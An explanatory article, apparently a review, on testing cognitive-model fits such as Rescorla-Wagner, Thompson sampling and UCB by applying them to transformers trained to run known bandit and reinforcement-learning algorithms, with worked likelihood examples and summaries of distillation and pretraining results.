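# Testing cognitive-model fits on transformers trained to run known algorithms

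## What does fitting a cognitive model to choices show, and how is the method checked?

A cognitive model of learning is a small formula, with a few free parameters, that uses a person's past choices and rewards to give the probability of each choice they might make next. Psychologists fit the formula to a record of real choices by searching for the parameter values that make the record most probable. They then treat the fitted values as facts about how the person learns, such as how much weight one new reward carries. Researchers use these fits to compare patients with healthy volunteers or to measure what a drug changes. They also fit several formulas to the same record to argue about which mechanism produces the behavior.

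Researchers have recently begun applying the method to language models. A record of a language model's choices in a learning task looks much like a person's, but nobody knows what learning algorithm produces those choices, so nobody can check whether the fit is correct. A check is possible with some smaller transformers, the type of network that underlies language models, because researchers have trained them to behave as a known learning algorithm would. In algorithm distillation, the network learns to predict the actions in the algorithm's recorded learning histories; in decision pretraining, it learns to predict the best action from a record of play. Fitting the psychologists' formulas to these transformers tests the method itself, because the results can be compared with the known algorithm.

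### The task and the learning rules

Most of this work uses a bandit task, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. In the simplest version, a person chooses repeatedly between two machines, A and B. Each pays 1 with a fixed probability unknown to the person, and otherwise pays 0. The person sees only what the chosen machine paid. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019), a widely used guide for beginners, uses 1,000 choices between machines that pay with probability 0.2 and 0.8 as its running example. The task is difficult because a player who always returns to the machine that has paid best so far may never find out that the other one is better, but continuing to try both gives up reward.

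The standard formula for learning in this task is the Rescorla-Wagner model. The learner holds an estimated value Q for each machine, starting at 0, and after playing machine A and receiving reward r changes the estimate for A:

Q(A) ← Q(A) + α [r − Q(A)]

The bracket is the prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward the learner expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error by which the estimate moves. Over many trials, the estimate becomes a weighted sum of past rewards, in which a reward from k updates ago has weight α(1 − α)^k. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) writes out a close relative of this model in the same way. With α = 0.5 the weights run 0.5, 0.25, 0.125; with α = 0.1 they run 0.1, 0.09, 0.081. The learning rate therefore also sets how fast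 the learner forgets old rewards. In the paper's version, the value of the unplayed machine also decays toward zero on every trial, whereas in the plain Rescorla-Wagner model it stays the same.

Values alone do not make a choice. The usual companion is the softmax rule:

P(A) = exp(βQ(A)) / [exp(βQ(A)) + exp(βQ(B))]

β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0 the learner chooses either machine with equal probability, and as β grows it chooses the higher-valued machine more often. With two machines, the choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the difference Q(A) − Q(B).

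Nothing in these two formulas registers how much evidence stands behind a value. A machine tried once and a machine tried a thousand times get the same treatment if their values are equal. Thompson sampling works differently. The learner keeps a whole probability distribution over each machine's payoff rate. For payoffs of 0 and 1 this can be a beta distribution, which two counts describe completely. Both counts start at 1, which makes every payoff rate equally likely; a reward adds one to the first count and a miss adds one to the second. To choose, the learner draws one random payoff rate from each machine's distribution and plays the machine with the highest draw. Writing θ for a machine's true payoff rate, this gives

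P(A) = P(θ(A) > θ(B), given the history)

which is the probability, on the evidence so far, that A is the better machine. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, give an example with three options. Long experience puts the first close to 0.6 and the second close to 0.4, and thin evidence puts the third at 0.4 too. Thompson sampling plays them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. A softmax over the three expected values would have to play the second and third equally often.

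The upper confidence bound rule, UCB, also responds to uncertainty, but without any randomness. In the original form, UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced, the learner plays every machine once and from then on plays the machine j with the highest score

m(j) + √(2 ln n / n(j))

where m(j) is the average reward from machine j so far, n(j) the number of times the learner has played it, and n the number of plays in all. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks when the learner plays the machine and creeps up again while the machine stands idle.

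### A fit on five trials

Suppose a player makes the five choices in the table below. The fourth column gives the Rescorla-Wagner values just before each choice, with α = 0.5. The fifth column gives the softmax probability of the player's choice, with β = 2, and the last column gives the probability of that choice under Thompson sampling.

| Trial | Choice | Reward | Q(A), Q(B) | Rescorla-Wagner | Thompson sampling |
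|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | A | 0 | 0.50, 0 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 3 | B | 0 | 0.25, 0 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 4 | A | 1 | 0.25, 0 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 5 | A | not needed | 0.625, 0 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The likelihood of the record is the product of the entries in a column, which is 0.067 for Rescorla-Wagner at these settings. Researchers usually add logarithms instead, because a product of a thousand small numbers would round to zero on a computer. The log-likelihood here is −2.71. Estimating the parameters means trying other values of α and β and keeping the pair with the highest likelihood. With β still at 2, a learning rate of 0.1 gives a likelihood of 0.040 and a learning rate of 0.9 gives 0.092. If the search continues, α goes to 1, β grows without limit, and the likelihood approaches 0.125. Those settings describe a player who repeats a choice that was just rewarded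 and chooses at random after one that was not.

Wilson and Collins write that an estimate at the edge of its range is "often, but not always, a red flag". Here the problem is that five trials are far too few. Longer records have a different problem. Zhu and colleagues show that the fitting problem is not convex, so a search that steadily improves the fit may not find the best one. The common remedy is to start the search from many places and keep the best result.

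Next comes the comparison between models. A model with more parameters can bend further toward any record, so the raw likelihoods are not a fair contest. The Bayesian information criterion, BIC, adds a charge for each parameter:

BIC = −2 × (best log-likelihood) + (number of parameters) × ln(number of trials)

The model with the lowest score is preferred. Two more candidate models come from Wilson and Collins. In random responding, the player ignores rewards and has only a fixed leaning toward one machine. In noisy win-stay-lose-shift, the player repeats a rewarded choice and switches after an unrewarded one, except for a fraction of choices made at random. If each machine has an even chance of being chosen on the first trial, the scores are as follows.

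| Model | Free parameters | Best log-likelihood | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 1 | −0.69 | 3.0 |
| Thompson sampling, counts starting at 1 | 0 | −2.37 | 4.7 |
| Random responding | 1 | −2.50 | 6.6 |
| Rescorla-Wagner with softmax | 2 | −2.08 | 7.4 |

Win-stay-lose-shift fits best by a wide margin, because the player stayed after both wins and switched after both losses. Five trials are too few to support a conclusion about a player, but the arithmetic is the same with a thousand. Researchers who left win-stay-lose-shift off the list of models would have reported that the player used Thompson sampling, and if they had left that off too, they would have reported that the player ignored rewards. In either case, they could not have known from the scores that a better-fitting model was missing.

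UCB1 is missing from the table for a reason. Before the fifth choice its score for A is 0.67 + 0.96 = 1.63 and its score for B is 0 + 1.67 = 1.67, so the rule demands B. The player chose A, to which UCB1 gives probability zero, and one such choice makes the likelihood of the whole record zero. Researchers who want to fit UCB to people therefore soften it. Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, used a formula that covers several strategies at once:

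P(A) = Φ(w₁V + w₂RU + w₃V/TU)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. V is the difference between the expected rewards of the two options. RU, relative uncertainty, is the difference between the standard deviations of the learner's beliefs about the two options. TU, total uncertainty, is the square root of the sum of the variances. The formula is a noisy UCB when w₃ is zero, Thompson sampling when w₂ is zero, and softmax-like choice based on value alone when both are zero.

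Tomov and colleagues scanned the brains of 31 people as they played two-armed bandits. All three fitted weights were above zero, and the full formula fit the choices better than UCB, Thompson sampling or softmax alone. The researchers concluded that people use both kinds of exploration, one driven by relative uncertainty and the other by total uncertainty. This is an ambitious use of the method because it infers separate computations in the brain from weights in a formula. To test the claim further, they also looked for each kind of uncertainty in brain activity.

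### Why the player can be a transformer

A transformer takes in a sequence of symbols and outputs a probability for each symbol that might come next. Training sets the network's internal numbers, called weights, which then stay fixed. The network can still predict better late in a sequence than early in it, because it has seen more symbols. This improvement without any change in the weights is called in-context learning.

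In a bandit task, the input is the list of choices and rewards so far. The network gives probabilities for options A and B, a program draws one of the two, the machine pays out or doesn't, and the program adds the choice and reward to the end of the list. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) describes the general form of this loop, in which each action comes from a policy that depends on the transcript so far and helps determine what evidence enters the transcript next. A bandit player therefore influences the evidence it learns from, unlike a network that learns from examples somebody else picked.

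The likelihood depends only on the choices, the rewards and the candidate formula, so the five-trial record above would give the same scores if a network had produced it. In some respects a network is a better subject than a person. An experimenter can read the network's probability for A directly, whereas estimating a person's takes many choices. The experimenter can also give the network a history that its own choices would never have produced, or repeat a history without the network remembering the first run, as a person would.

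The Rescorla-Wagner model describes a learner that carries a value from trial to trial and adjusts it slightly each time. A transformer doesn't have to work that way, because its input at every choice includes the full list of past trials. The shared record doesn't show this difference.

### Parameter recovery and model recovery

Before trusting a fit, researchers are supposed to check that the fitting procedure works on choices whose source they know. Wilson and Collins made two such checks standard advice.

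In parameter recovery, the researcher simulates a player from a model with chosen parameter values, fits the same model to the simulated choices, and checks whether the fitted values match the chosen ones. Wilson and Collins did this 1,000 times for the Rescorla-Wagner model, with 1,000 trials per simulation and learning rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The fitted values agreed fairly well with the true ones. Agreement was best for inverse temperatures between 1 and 10, and outside that range the fitted learning rates were less accurate too. Recovery is harder at the extremes because very high inverse temperatures all produce nearly the same choices, and very low ones produce choices so random that they reveal little about the parameter values.

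Model recovery applies the same idea to comparing models. The researcher simulates data from each candidate model, fits every model to every simulated data set, and counts how often each one fits best. The counts go into a confusion matrix, with a row for the model that generated the data and a column for the model that fitted best. If the method worked perfectly, all the counts would lie on the diagonal. Wilson and Collins did this with five models: random responding, win-stay-lose-shift, Rescorla-Wagner, a "choice kernel" (a habit of repeating recent choices whether or not they were rewarded), and Rescorla-Wagner combined with the choice kernel. The two extreme cases from their noisier simulation are shown below, with the wrong answers combined.

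| Model that generated the data | Same model fitted best | Another model fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| Random responding | 100% | 0% |
| Rescorla-Wagner plus choice kernel | 30% | 70% |

A researcher with real data knows which model won and wants to know which one generated the choices, so they need to read the matrix down its columns. If all five models are equally likely beforehand, a win for the combined model is correct 97% of the time, while a win for random responding is correct only 54% of the time. The combined model seldom wins, and it almost never wins on data generated by another model. The 54% figure implies that random responding won on about a fifth of the data sets generated by the other four models, on average.

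These figures also depend on how noisy the simulated players are. When Wilson and Collins made the players' choices less noisy by adding 1 to every inverse temperature, they could tell the same models apart much more easily. A confusion matrix therefore holds only for the parameter range used to make it, which the researcher has some freedom to choose. In *Ultrasound neuromodulation reveals distinct roles of the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex*, for example, the experimenters excluded the tenth of sampled values closest to zero for several parameters. This was reasonable because a complex model with a parameter near zero is practically a simpler model, but it also makes recovery look better than it would be for subjects whose real values are near zero.

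### Data from outside the candidate set

Both checks use only data simulated from models on the candidate list, and this limit matters most for transformers. The ultrasound study took 1,000 parameter settings for each of seven candidate models, simulated 7,000 data sets and carried out 49,000 fits. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* did the same with twelve models and a twelve-by-twelve matrix, and concluded that the analysis "rules out that the two model families were confused". The analysis supports that conclusion for data produced by one of the twelve models, but more fits of the same sort will not show which model would fit best if the data came from a different kind of learner.

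Wilson and Collins call successful recovery a best-case scenario, because they think it unlikely that any set of models a researcher tries will contain the one that really generates human behavior. In one example of what happens when it doesn't, they simulated Rescorla-Wagner players with an added preference for one side, then fitted the ordinary model, which has no term for that preference. The model could account for the preference only through its learning rate and its inverse temperature, which controls how noisy choices are. The estimates of both were much less accurate than when the fitted model included the side preference.

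Wilson and Collins take another example, about choosing between models, from Palminteri and colleagues. A simulated player learns from rewards in a task where the good option becomes the bad one partway through. The researcher fits two models to the player's choices, win-stay-lose-shift and the choice kernel, neither of which is the true model. The choice kernel fits better, even though rewards have no effect in it, because a learner who has found the good option tends to repeat it. A further step, which Wilson and Collins call validation, exposes the mistake. The researcher has the winning model play the task with its fitted parameters and checks whether it behaves like the subject. The choice kernel fails this check because it never switches when the good option changes.

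Many questions about cognitive-model fits can be answered without training a transformer, because a few lines of code can simulate a learner from outside the candidate set. For example, to learn what results a Rescorla-Wagner fit gives on Thompson sampling, researchers can simulate Thompson sampling and fit the model to its choices. But a simulated Thompson sampler follows its rule exactly, keeps the two counts the textbook specifies, and errs only in ways the programmer wrote in. A trained transformer is more like a language model in that it computes its choices from the whole transcript, approximates its target algorithm better on some histories than on others, and may have learned a method nobody had in mind. Researchers can therefore use it to test the fitting method on a learner that is outside the candidate set and shares these features with a language model, while knowing at least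 part of the right answer.

### What counts as the right algorithm

Judging whether a fit got the algorithm right requires a criterion for being right. Wu and colleagues divide any interactive learner into a state that summarizes the history, an update that changes the state when a new result arrives, and a rule that turns the state into a choice. Under this division, a fit can be right at any of three levels.

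At the policy level, the fitted model gives the same choice probabilities as the learner for every history. At the state level, the learner's choices depend on the quantities in the model, such as a value for each machine or a pair of counts, and these quantities change from trial to trial according to the model's update rule. At the implementation level, the model also describes the internal steps by which the learner computes those quantities.

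A Rescorla-Wagner learner's behavior over five trials can be reproduced by a table with one row for every history that could come before a choice. Each trial can go four ways (two machines, paid or not), so the table has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 rows, each holding the learner's probability of choosing A. A player who looks up the row and chooses with that probability behaves exactly like the learner. Fitting the Rescorla-Wagner model to this player's choices would return the correct learning rate and a perfect match. The fit would be right about the policy but wrong about the state, because the table doesn't store Q(A) or Q(B) and updates nothing. A second player keeps the full list of trials and, at each choice, recomputes Q(A) and Q(B) as weighted sums of past rewards, with the weights α(1 − α)^k. These values change from one trial to the next exactly as the Rescorla-Wagner update specifies,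 so the fit is right about the state as well. But this player never computes a prediction error, so the fit is wrong about the implementation if the formula is read as a description of the steps.

These players have identical choice probabilities, so no record of choices, however long, can tell them apart. Wu and colleagues point out that, for learners in general, any policy over a limited number of trials can be written with the whole history as its state, and that finding the candidate whose choices are closest to the learner's "does not identify a unique internal algorithm". Psychologists still often want to know the state. Wilson and Collins write that if one takes a model seriously, its hidden quantities should have some representation in the mind and brain. Tomov and colleagues scanned their subjects for this reason. The equivalent for a transformer is to look inside the network.

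Even a policy-level claim requires more than a good fit on the trials that happened to occur. The usual measure of how far two policies differ on a given history is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their choice probabilities. With two options, this equals the absolute difference in the probability of choosing A. In the five-trial example, Rescorla-Wagner and Thompson sampling are 0.02 apart before the last choice and 0.12 apart before the third. UCB1 is about 0.8 away from both before the last choice. Thousands of trials with histories mostly like the one before the last choice could therefore provide little evidence for distinguishing Rescorla-Wagner from Thompson sampling, although they would rule out UCB1 immediately.

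## How are transformers trained to run a known algorithm?

Fitting a cognitive model to a transformer tests the fitting method only if researchers know, independently of the fit, what the transformer computes. The first way to know this is to choose the training data and loss so that the choice probabilities of a perfectly trained network can be derived mathematically, which gives a correct answer at the policy level. The second is to write out weights that carry out each step of an algorithm and check whether training arrives at them, which gives a correct answer at the implementation level. Algorithm distillation (2022) and decision pretraining (2023) use the first approach. Work on the second approach for reinforcement learning began in 2023 and 2024, and by 2026 it included a proof that training reaches such weights under certain conditions.

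### Algorithm distillation

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, started from ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms, which are programs that improve at a task by trial and error. They ran each one from scratch on many separate tasks and saved the whole learning history: every observation, action and reward, from the first clumsy attempts to near-perfect play. Then they trained a transformer to predict each action from what came before it. The loss is

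L = −Σ log p(aₜ | history before step t, observation at step t)

summed over the steps of all the histories. In a bandit task there is nothing to observe, and the history is just the list of choices and rewards. A psychologist who fits a Rescorla-Wagner model minimizes the same quantity. But the psychologist adjusts two parameters inside a formula for learning, whereas Laskin and colleagues adjusted roughly a million weights in a network that started without any such formula.

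The network learns to improve only if its training data show improvement. The same kind of network trained on recorded expert play alone failed to explore in most tasks. The input also has to be long enough to contain some progress. The network needed a record of two to four episodes, or attempts at a task, to learn near-optimally. The training tasks also have to vary. In one task, the player searches a nine-by-nine grid for an invisible key and then an invisible door, which allows 6,561 combinations of positions. Networks trained on 18 or fewer combinations did not learn in context on new ones, and the best networks had trained on 1,212 and 2,424.

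In deployment, the network starts with an empty record and plays in the same loop as before, with each choice and its reward added to the input for the next choice. The record holds a limited number of steps, so the oldest ones drop out during a long run.

One of the experiments distilled a UCB algorithm into a transformer, using a bandit task with ten machines and 100 trials. Rewards came mostly from the odd-numbered machines in 95% of training tasks and mostly from the even-numbered machines in 95% of test tasks. The distilled transformer earned nearly as much as UCB on the test tasks. A network trained on expert play did badly, and so did RL², an older method that trains a recurrent network to maximize its own total reward. This is good evidence that the distilled transformer had learned to explore, not just to prefer odd-numbered machines. However, the scores measure reward relative to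 UCB, and two players can earn the same reward while making different choices.

### A transformer that learned faster than its source

On the grid tasks, the transformer needed far less experience than its source algorithm to reach good play because of how Laskin and colleagues prepared the histories. The source was A3C, in which many copies of the player, called actors, explore in parallel and pool their experience to improve one shared policy. The researchers used 100 actors and saved each actor's history separately. Each history therefore shows a player improving much faster than its own experience could explain, because it leaves out the experience of the other 99. The transformer learned to improve at that pace using only a single stream of experience.

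A second experiment produced the same effect with only one actor. The researchers ran A3C on 2,048 tasks for 2,000 episodes each and kept every tenth episode, leaving 200 in each history. The transformer trained on these thinned histories again learned much faster than A3C. In the main experiments, however, the source algorithms ended at slightly higher performance.

When someone fits a model to such a network, the correct answer is therefore the algorithm as it appears in the kept trials. Imagine a Rescorla-Wagner learner with a learning rate of 0.05 that plays the same machine ten times between one kept trial and the next. Its estimate moves, on average, 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of the way to the machine's payoff rate. A network trained on the kept trials would have to match this jump, so the learner's rate of 0.05 would not describe the network.

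Smaller training decisions can also change what the network learns to imitate. On their hardest grid task, Laskin and colleagues used label smoothing, which took a fifth of the target probability away from the recorded action and spread it evenly over all the actions. Even a network that fit these targets perfectly would choose more randomly than the source algorithm.

### When the source algorithms differ

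A source chooses option a after history h with probability π(a | h). If h appears many times in the training data, the network's average loss on it is −Σ π(a | h) log p(a | h), which is smallest when p(a | h) equals π(a | h). So with a single source, a network that minimized the loss on every history would reproduce the source's policy exactly.

Now suppose the histories come from several sources, such as Rescorla-Wagner learners with different learning rates, and nothing in a history states which source produced it. The loss is then smallest at an average over the sources k:

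p(a | h) = Σₖ w(k | h) πₖ(a | h)

By Bayes' rule, the weight w(k | h) is proportional to source k's share of the training data multiplied by the probability that source k would have made the choices in h. That probability is the likelihood a psychologist computes when fitting a model. The reward probabilities cancel if the sources faced the same mix of tasks, because each machine's reward probabilities are the same whichever source plays it.

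Suppose half the training histories come from a learner with a learning rate of 0.1 and half from a learner with a rate of 0.9, both with an inverse temperature of 2. In the five-trial record from earlier (A paid, A didn't, B didn't, A paid, then A again), the first four choices have a likelihood of 0.068 under the slow learner and 0.106 under the fast one, so the learners get weights of 0.39 and 0.61. On the fifth trial, the slow learner would choose A with probability 0.59 and the fast learner with probability 0.86. The ideal network predicts the weighted average, 0.75, which matches neither learner.

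The result looks different when the network plays by itself. Its early choices happen to resemble one source more than the other, and as they become part of the history, they shift the weight toward that source. Over a whole run, the choices have the same distribution as if the experimenter had picked one source at random and let it play throughout. Fitting a long run would therefore recover a learning rate near 0.1 or near 0.9, and another run might give the other value. To see the mixture directly, the experimenter has to supply the history and read off the probabilities. With a limited queue, the choices that favored one source eventually drop out of the input, which further complicates the result.

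Sources with identical settings can also differ. Each A3C run starts from its own random weights, and experience from other actors changes its policy during the run. None of this appears in the saved history, so the distilled network can only average over it. Lin, Bai and Mei (2024) prove the general form of this result in *Transformers as Decision Makers*. A network trained to predict the actions of an "expert", which may have information the network lacks, imitates the expert's choice probabilities averaged over everything the history does not determine.

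### Decision pretraining

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, changed what the network predicts. Their training data contain no learning algorithm for it to copy. The experimenter draws a task at random, produces a record of interactions with it by any convenient means, and labels the record with the best action, which the experimenter can look up because they made the task. The network learns to predict this label from the first j interactions, for every j up to the length of the record:

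L = −Σⱼ log p(a* | first j interactions)

In the main bandit experiment, each task had five machines, with average payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The records were 500 trials long, and their choices were drawn using random frequencies unrelated to which machine was best.

A history leaves the best action uncertain, because many tasks could have produced it. In the two-machine example, suppose the payoff rates are uniform between 0 and 1. Among all the training records that begin with the first four trials above, A is the better machine in 80%. A network that gives A the probability p has an average loss of −0.8 ln p − 0.2 ln(1 − p) on these records. This is 0.69 at p = 0.5, 0.64 at p = 0.95, and reaches its minimum of 0.50 at p = 0.8. In general, the loss is smallest when

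p(a | h) = P(a is the best action | h)

and an experimenter who draws the network's choice from these probabilities gets Thompson sampling. Nobody told the network to explore, but its choices vary because the training labels varied.

Lee and colleagues prove the equivalence under several assumptions. The trained network must match the ideal probabilities exactly, and the training distribution must cover every history the network will receive. The training records must also be what they call compliant, meaning that the choices in them may depend on earlier choices and rewards but not on any other knowledge of the task. In tasks with several steps per episode, the network's input must include the actions it has already taken in the current episode, because posterior sampling draws one guess about the task and acts on it for the whole episode. Bandits don't need this addition because each episode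 is a single choice.

If the records are compliant, then by Bayes' rule only the rewards in them, not the choices, carry information about which machine is best. Random play, Thompson sampling and any other method of collecting the data should then produce the same ideal network. Expert demonstrations break this assumption because a choice of machine A is itself evidence that A is good. A network trained on such demonstrations would also count its own past choices as evidence if it played alone. When Lee and colleagues trained a second network on records that contained extra choices of the best machine, it behaved more like a cautious rule that picks the machine with the highest *lower* confidence bound.

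How actions are selected and which prior is assumed both matter when fitting a model to the network's choices. In online play, Lee and colleagues sampled actions from the network's probabilities, but when the network based its choice on a fixed record, they took the most probable action. The same weights therefore produce Thompson sampling in the first case and a deterministic rule in the second. The theorem's Thompson sampler uses the distribution of the training tasks as its prior. The one that Lee and colleagues ran for comparison assumed normally distributed average payoffs, although those in the tasks were uniformly distributed, so its choice probabilities differ slightly from those of an ideal network.

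The usual measure of performance in these experiments is regret, the total reward lost by not choosing the best option every time. Over 500 trials on 200 new tasks, the network's regret matched that of UCB and Thompson sampling. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues used linear bandits, where each option has a list of numerical features and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them. Learning about one option therefore also gives information about the others. They collected the training records with an ordinary Thompson sampler that ignored this structure. The trained network did much better than that sampler and nearly matched LinUCB, a version of UCB that receives the features in advance. The derivation predicts this result, because the network's prior comes from the tasks, and the tasks were linear. A researcher who assumed that the network had copied the Thompson sampler would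 have treated the wrong algorithm as the correct answer.

The method needs labels that are often unavailable outside simulations. Lee and colleagues tried labels from agents trained separately on each task by another reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, and the network did about as well on a grid task as it did with exact labels. Experiments are needed to test whether networks trained on exact labels give Thompson sampling's probabilities for each history.

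### Existence of weights and success of training

The derivations so far describe a perfect network, so they don't show whether a transformer of reasonable size can compute the ideal probabilities, or whether training finds weights that do. Lin and colleagues addressed both questions for linear bandits.

Their first algorithm is LinUCB, which estimates the reward weights by ridge regression, a form of least squares that favors small weights, and adds a bonus to options whose features past choices have covered poorly. They used a slightly softened version that passes the scores through a softmax. They proved that, for any chosen error, there is a transformer whose log-probabilities stay within that error of this version's for every option on every trial. For T trials, the number of layers grows roughly as √T, because the layers carry out the regression as a series of gradient steps. They proved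 a similar result for Thompson sampling, also with roughly √T layers, but that match holds only with high probability over the histories.

These are existence results: somebody who set the weights by hand could make the transformer run the algorithm. They do not tell us what a trained transformer does, since many other settings of the weights may predict the training data about as well. A further theorem concerns the weights that fit the training data best. If rewards are at most 1 in size, the expected total reward under these weights differs from that of the ideal policy by at most

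c T² √R (√(log(N T/δ) / n) + √ε)

with probability 1 − δ. Here c is a constant, n is the number of training records, N measures how many distinguishable policies the transformer can express, and ε measures how far its best possible weights fall short of the ideal. R compares the records that the ideal policy would produce with those in the training data. It equals 1 in algorithm distillation, where the two coincide. In decision pretraining it can grow exponentially with T.

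Combining the theorems gives regret bounds for both kinds of training. The leading term is on the order of d√T log T for algorithm distillation from LinUCB, where d is the number of features, and nearly the same for decision pretraining. Each bound also includes a term for imperfect imitation, which shrinks slowly as n grows. In Lin and colleagues' simulations, T was 200 and n was 100,000, so T²/√n is about 126, before multiplication by a factor that grows with the size of the network. Regret can't exceed 200 over 200 trials with rewards of 0 or 1, so the bound guarantees very little at this scale, and the evidence has to come from the experiments. The theorem also assumes that training has found the best-fitting weights, which gradient descent on a deep network may not do.

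In experiments, Lin and colleagues' eight-layer transformers did better than the bound requires. On linear bandits with ten options and five features, a transformer distilled from LinUCB had slightly more regret than LinUCB and less than the Thompson sampler they ran for comparison. On bandits with five options and rewards of 0 or 1, a transformer distilled from UCB had the same regret as UCB. With decision pretraining on the same five-option task, the transformer's regret followed Thompson sampling's, even though UCB did better there. This last result is informative because a network that had simply become good at bandits would not be expected to reproduce Thompson sampling's extra regret.

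They then varied how the training records for decision pretraining were collected. This affected the results in the simulations, although by Lee and colleagues' theorem it should make no difference as long as the records are compliant. When all the records came from random choices, the transformer imitated Thompson sampling for about the first 30 trials and then accumulated more regret. This is probably because Thompson sampling soon settles on one machine, and a random player almost never produces the long one-sided histories that result. Exact training would still cover these rare histories, but training on a finite sample covers them badly.

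In early experiments, Lin and colleagues also found that their transformers generalized poorly when the reward distribution changed or the task ran longer than in training, unlike the distilled transformer in the reversed bandit task. They point out that their guarantee covers only histories like those in training, even though the hand-built weights work on all histories. They leave open which algorithm the trained network implements.

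### Weights that can be written out

For Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, the trouble with Lin and colleagues' construction was that it is complicated and that nobody had shown training to produce it. They chose a simpler problem. Their transformer makes no choices; it estimates the value of a state, meaning the total future reward to expect from it, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. The standard method is temporal-difference learning, or TD. It represents a state by a list of features φ(s), estimates the value as v(s) = w·φ(s), and after a reward r and a move to state s′ updates the weights:

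w ← w + α [r + γv(s′) − v(s)] φ(s)

The term in brackets is a prediction error. If γ is 0 and each machine in a bandit task is treated as a state with its own feature, the whole update is the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

Wang and colleagues used linear attention, a simplified form of the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions in its input. Each column of the input holds the features of one state, the discounted features of the next state, and the reward. A final column holds the state whose value the experimenter wants. The researchers wrote down two small matrices per layer and proved that each layer then performs

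w ← w + (α/n) Σⱼ [rⱼ + γv(s′ⱼ) − v(sⱼ)] φ(sⱼ)

where the sum runs over all n recorded steps. One can follow the computation in the bottom row of the input. It starts out as the list of rewards, and after each layer it contains the prediction errors under the latest weights. In the final column the same row contains the estimated value, with a minus sign.

This network computes prediction errors, but in a different order from a Rescorla-Wagner learner, because each layer processes the whole record at once. For example, suppose a bandit record contains three plays of machine A and one unrewarded play of B, with γ = 0 and α = 1. After two layers, the estimate for A does not depend on the order of its rewards, whereas a Rescorla-Wagner learner gives more weight to recent ones.

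| Rewards from A, in order | Two-layer construction | Rescorla-Wagner, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.625 | 0.750 |

With more layers the estimate approaches the plain average, 0.667. On the first row, the two methods agree exactly.

Wang and colleagues found two implementations for a network with one layer. In the full version, one block of weights subtracts the value of the current state and another adds the discounted value of the next state. The shorter version leaves out the second block. With only one layer, the two versions give the same output on every input despite their different weights, because all the value estimates start at zero and every prediction error therefore equals the reward.

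Wang and colleagues trained transformers on randomly generated chains of states, with the sole aim of predicting values well and no algorithm to copy. After 4,000 tasks, the matrices of a three-layer network whose layers shared weights, averaged over 30 training runs, closely matched the full version of TD. Networks with two, three or four layers always learned the full version, while one-layer networks learned the shorter one. TD also emerged in a separate experiment in which each layer had its own weights. The researchers showed that other weights would have implemented a rival method called residual gradient, but training did not produce them. TD failed to appear when the features, or the rules for moving between states, were the same in every task.

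The proof about training is more limited than these results. It covers one layer and the average update, and it identifies a set of weight settings that training never leaves once it enters. Only some of these settings run TD, and the proof does not show that training ever enters the set.

*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) partly closes this gap and extends the approach to methods that learn how to act, such as SARSA, which applies the TD update to pairs of states and actions. The transformer receives the current estimates and a short stretch of recent experience, and outputs new estimates. An ordinary program uses these to choose the next actions, usually the ones that look best and occasionally random ones, and feeds the new experience back in. The paper gives weights with which a single layer of linear attention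 performs the SARSA update exactly. It does the same for actor-critic, a method that learns a policy and a value function together.

For a bandit task, this gives an exact Rescorla-Wagner learner. With γ = 0, one feature per machine and one trial of experience at a time, the transformer outputs Q(A) + α[r − Q(A)] for the machine just played, and its weights set α. A correct answer at the state level is easy to give here because the estimates are plain numbers in the input. But the transformer performs only the update, while the program stores the estimates and applies the choice rule.

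Liang and Lai trained the network to match the output of the SARSA update. They proved that if the weights start close enough to a correct solution and the training tasks are varied enough, training converges to a correct solution exponentially fast. There are many correct solutions, because doubling one of the matrices and halving the other leaves the network's output unchanged. The proof treats training as a continuous process on unlimited data. In the experiments, the weights started at small random values rather than near a solution, although the researchers had already set the blocks that the solution doesn't need to zero. After 5,000 random tasks, the learned weights pointed in the same direction as the constructed ones, with a cosine similarity of 1.000. On 100 new tasks, the rewards under the transformer's updates closely followed those under SARSA.

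The agreement depended on the architecture and the form of the input. A network with two attention heads and a ReLU nonlinearity also matched its teacher, but single-head networks with ReLU or softmax, the kind of attention used in ordinary language models, did not. In the actor-critic version, the input normally includes a precomputed term that indicates how each action should change the policy. When Liang and Lai replaced this term with the raw features, the transformer no longer recovered the exact policy update.

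## Does the trained transformer run the algorithm it was trained on?

If fitting a Rescorla-Wagner model to a transformer distilled from UCB gives a puzzling result, either the fitting method failed or the transformer never behaved like UCB. Researchers have to test the trained network to find out which, because the derivations for distillation and decision pretraining apply to a network that has minimized its loss exactly, and real networks only come close.

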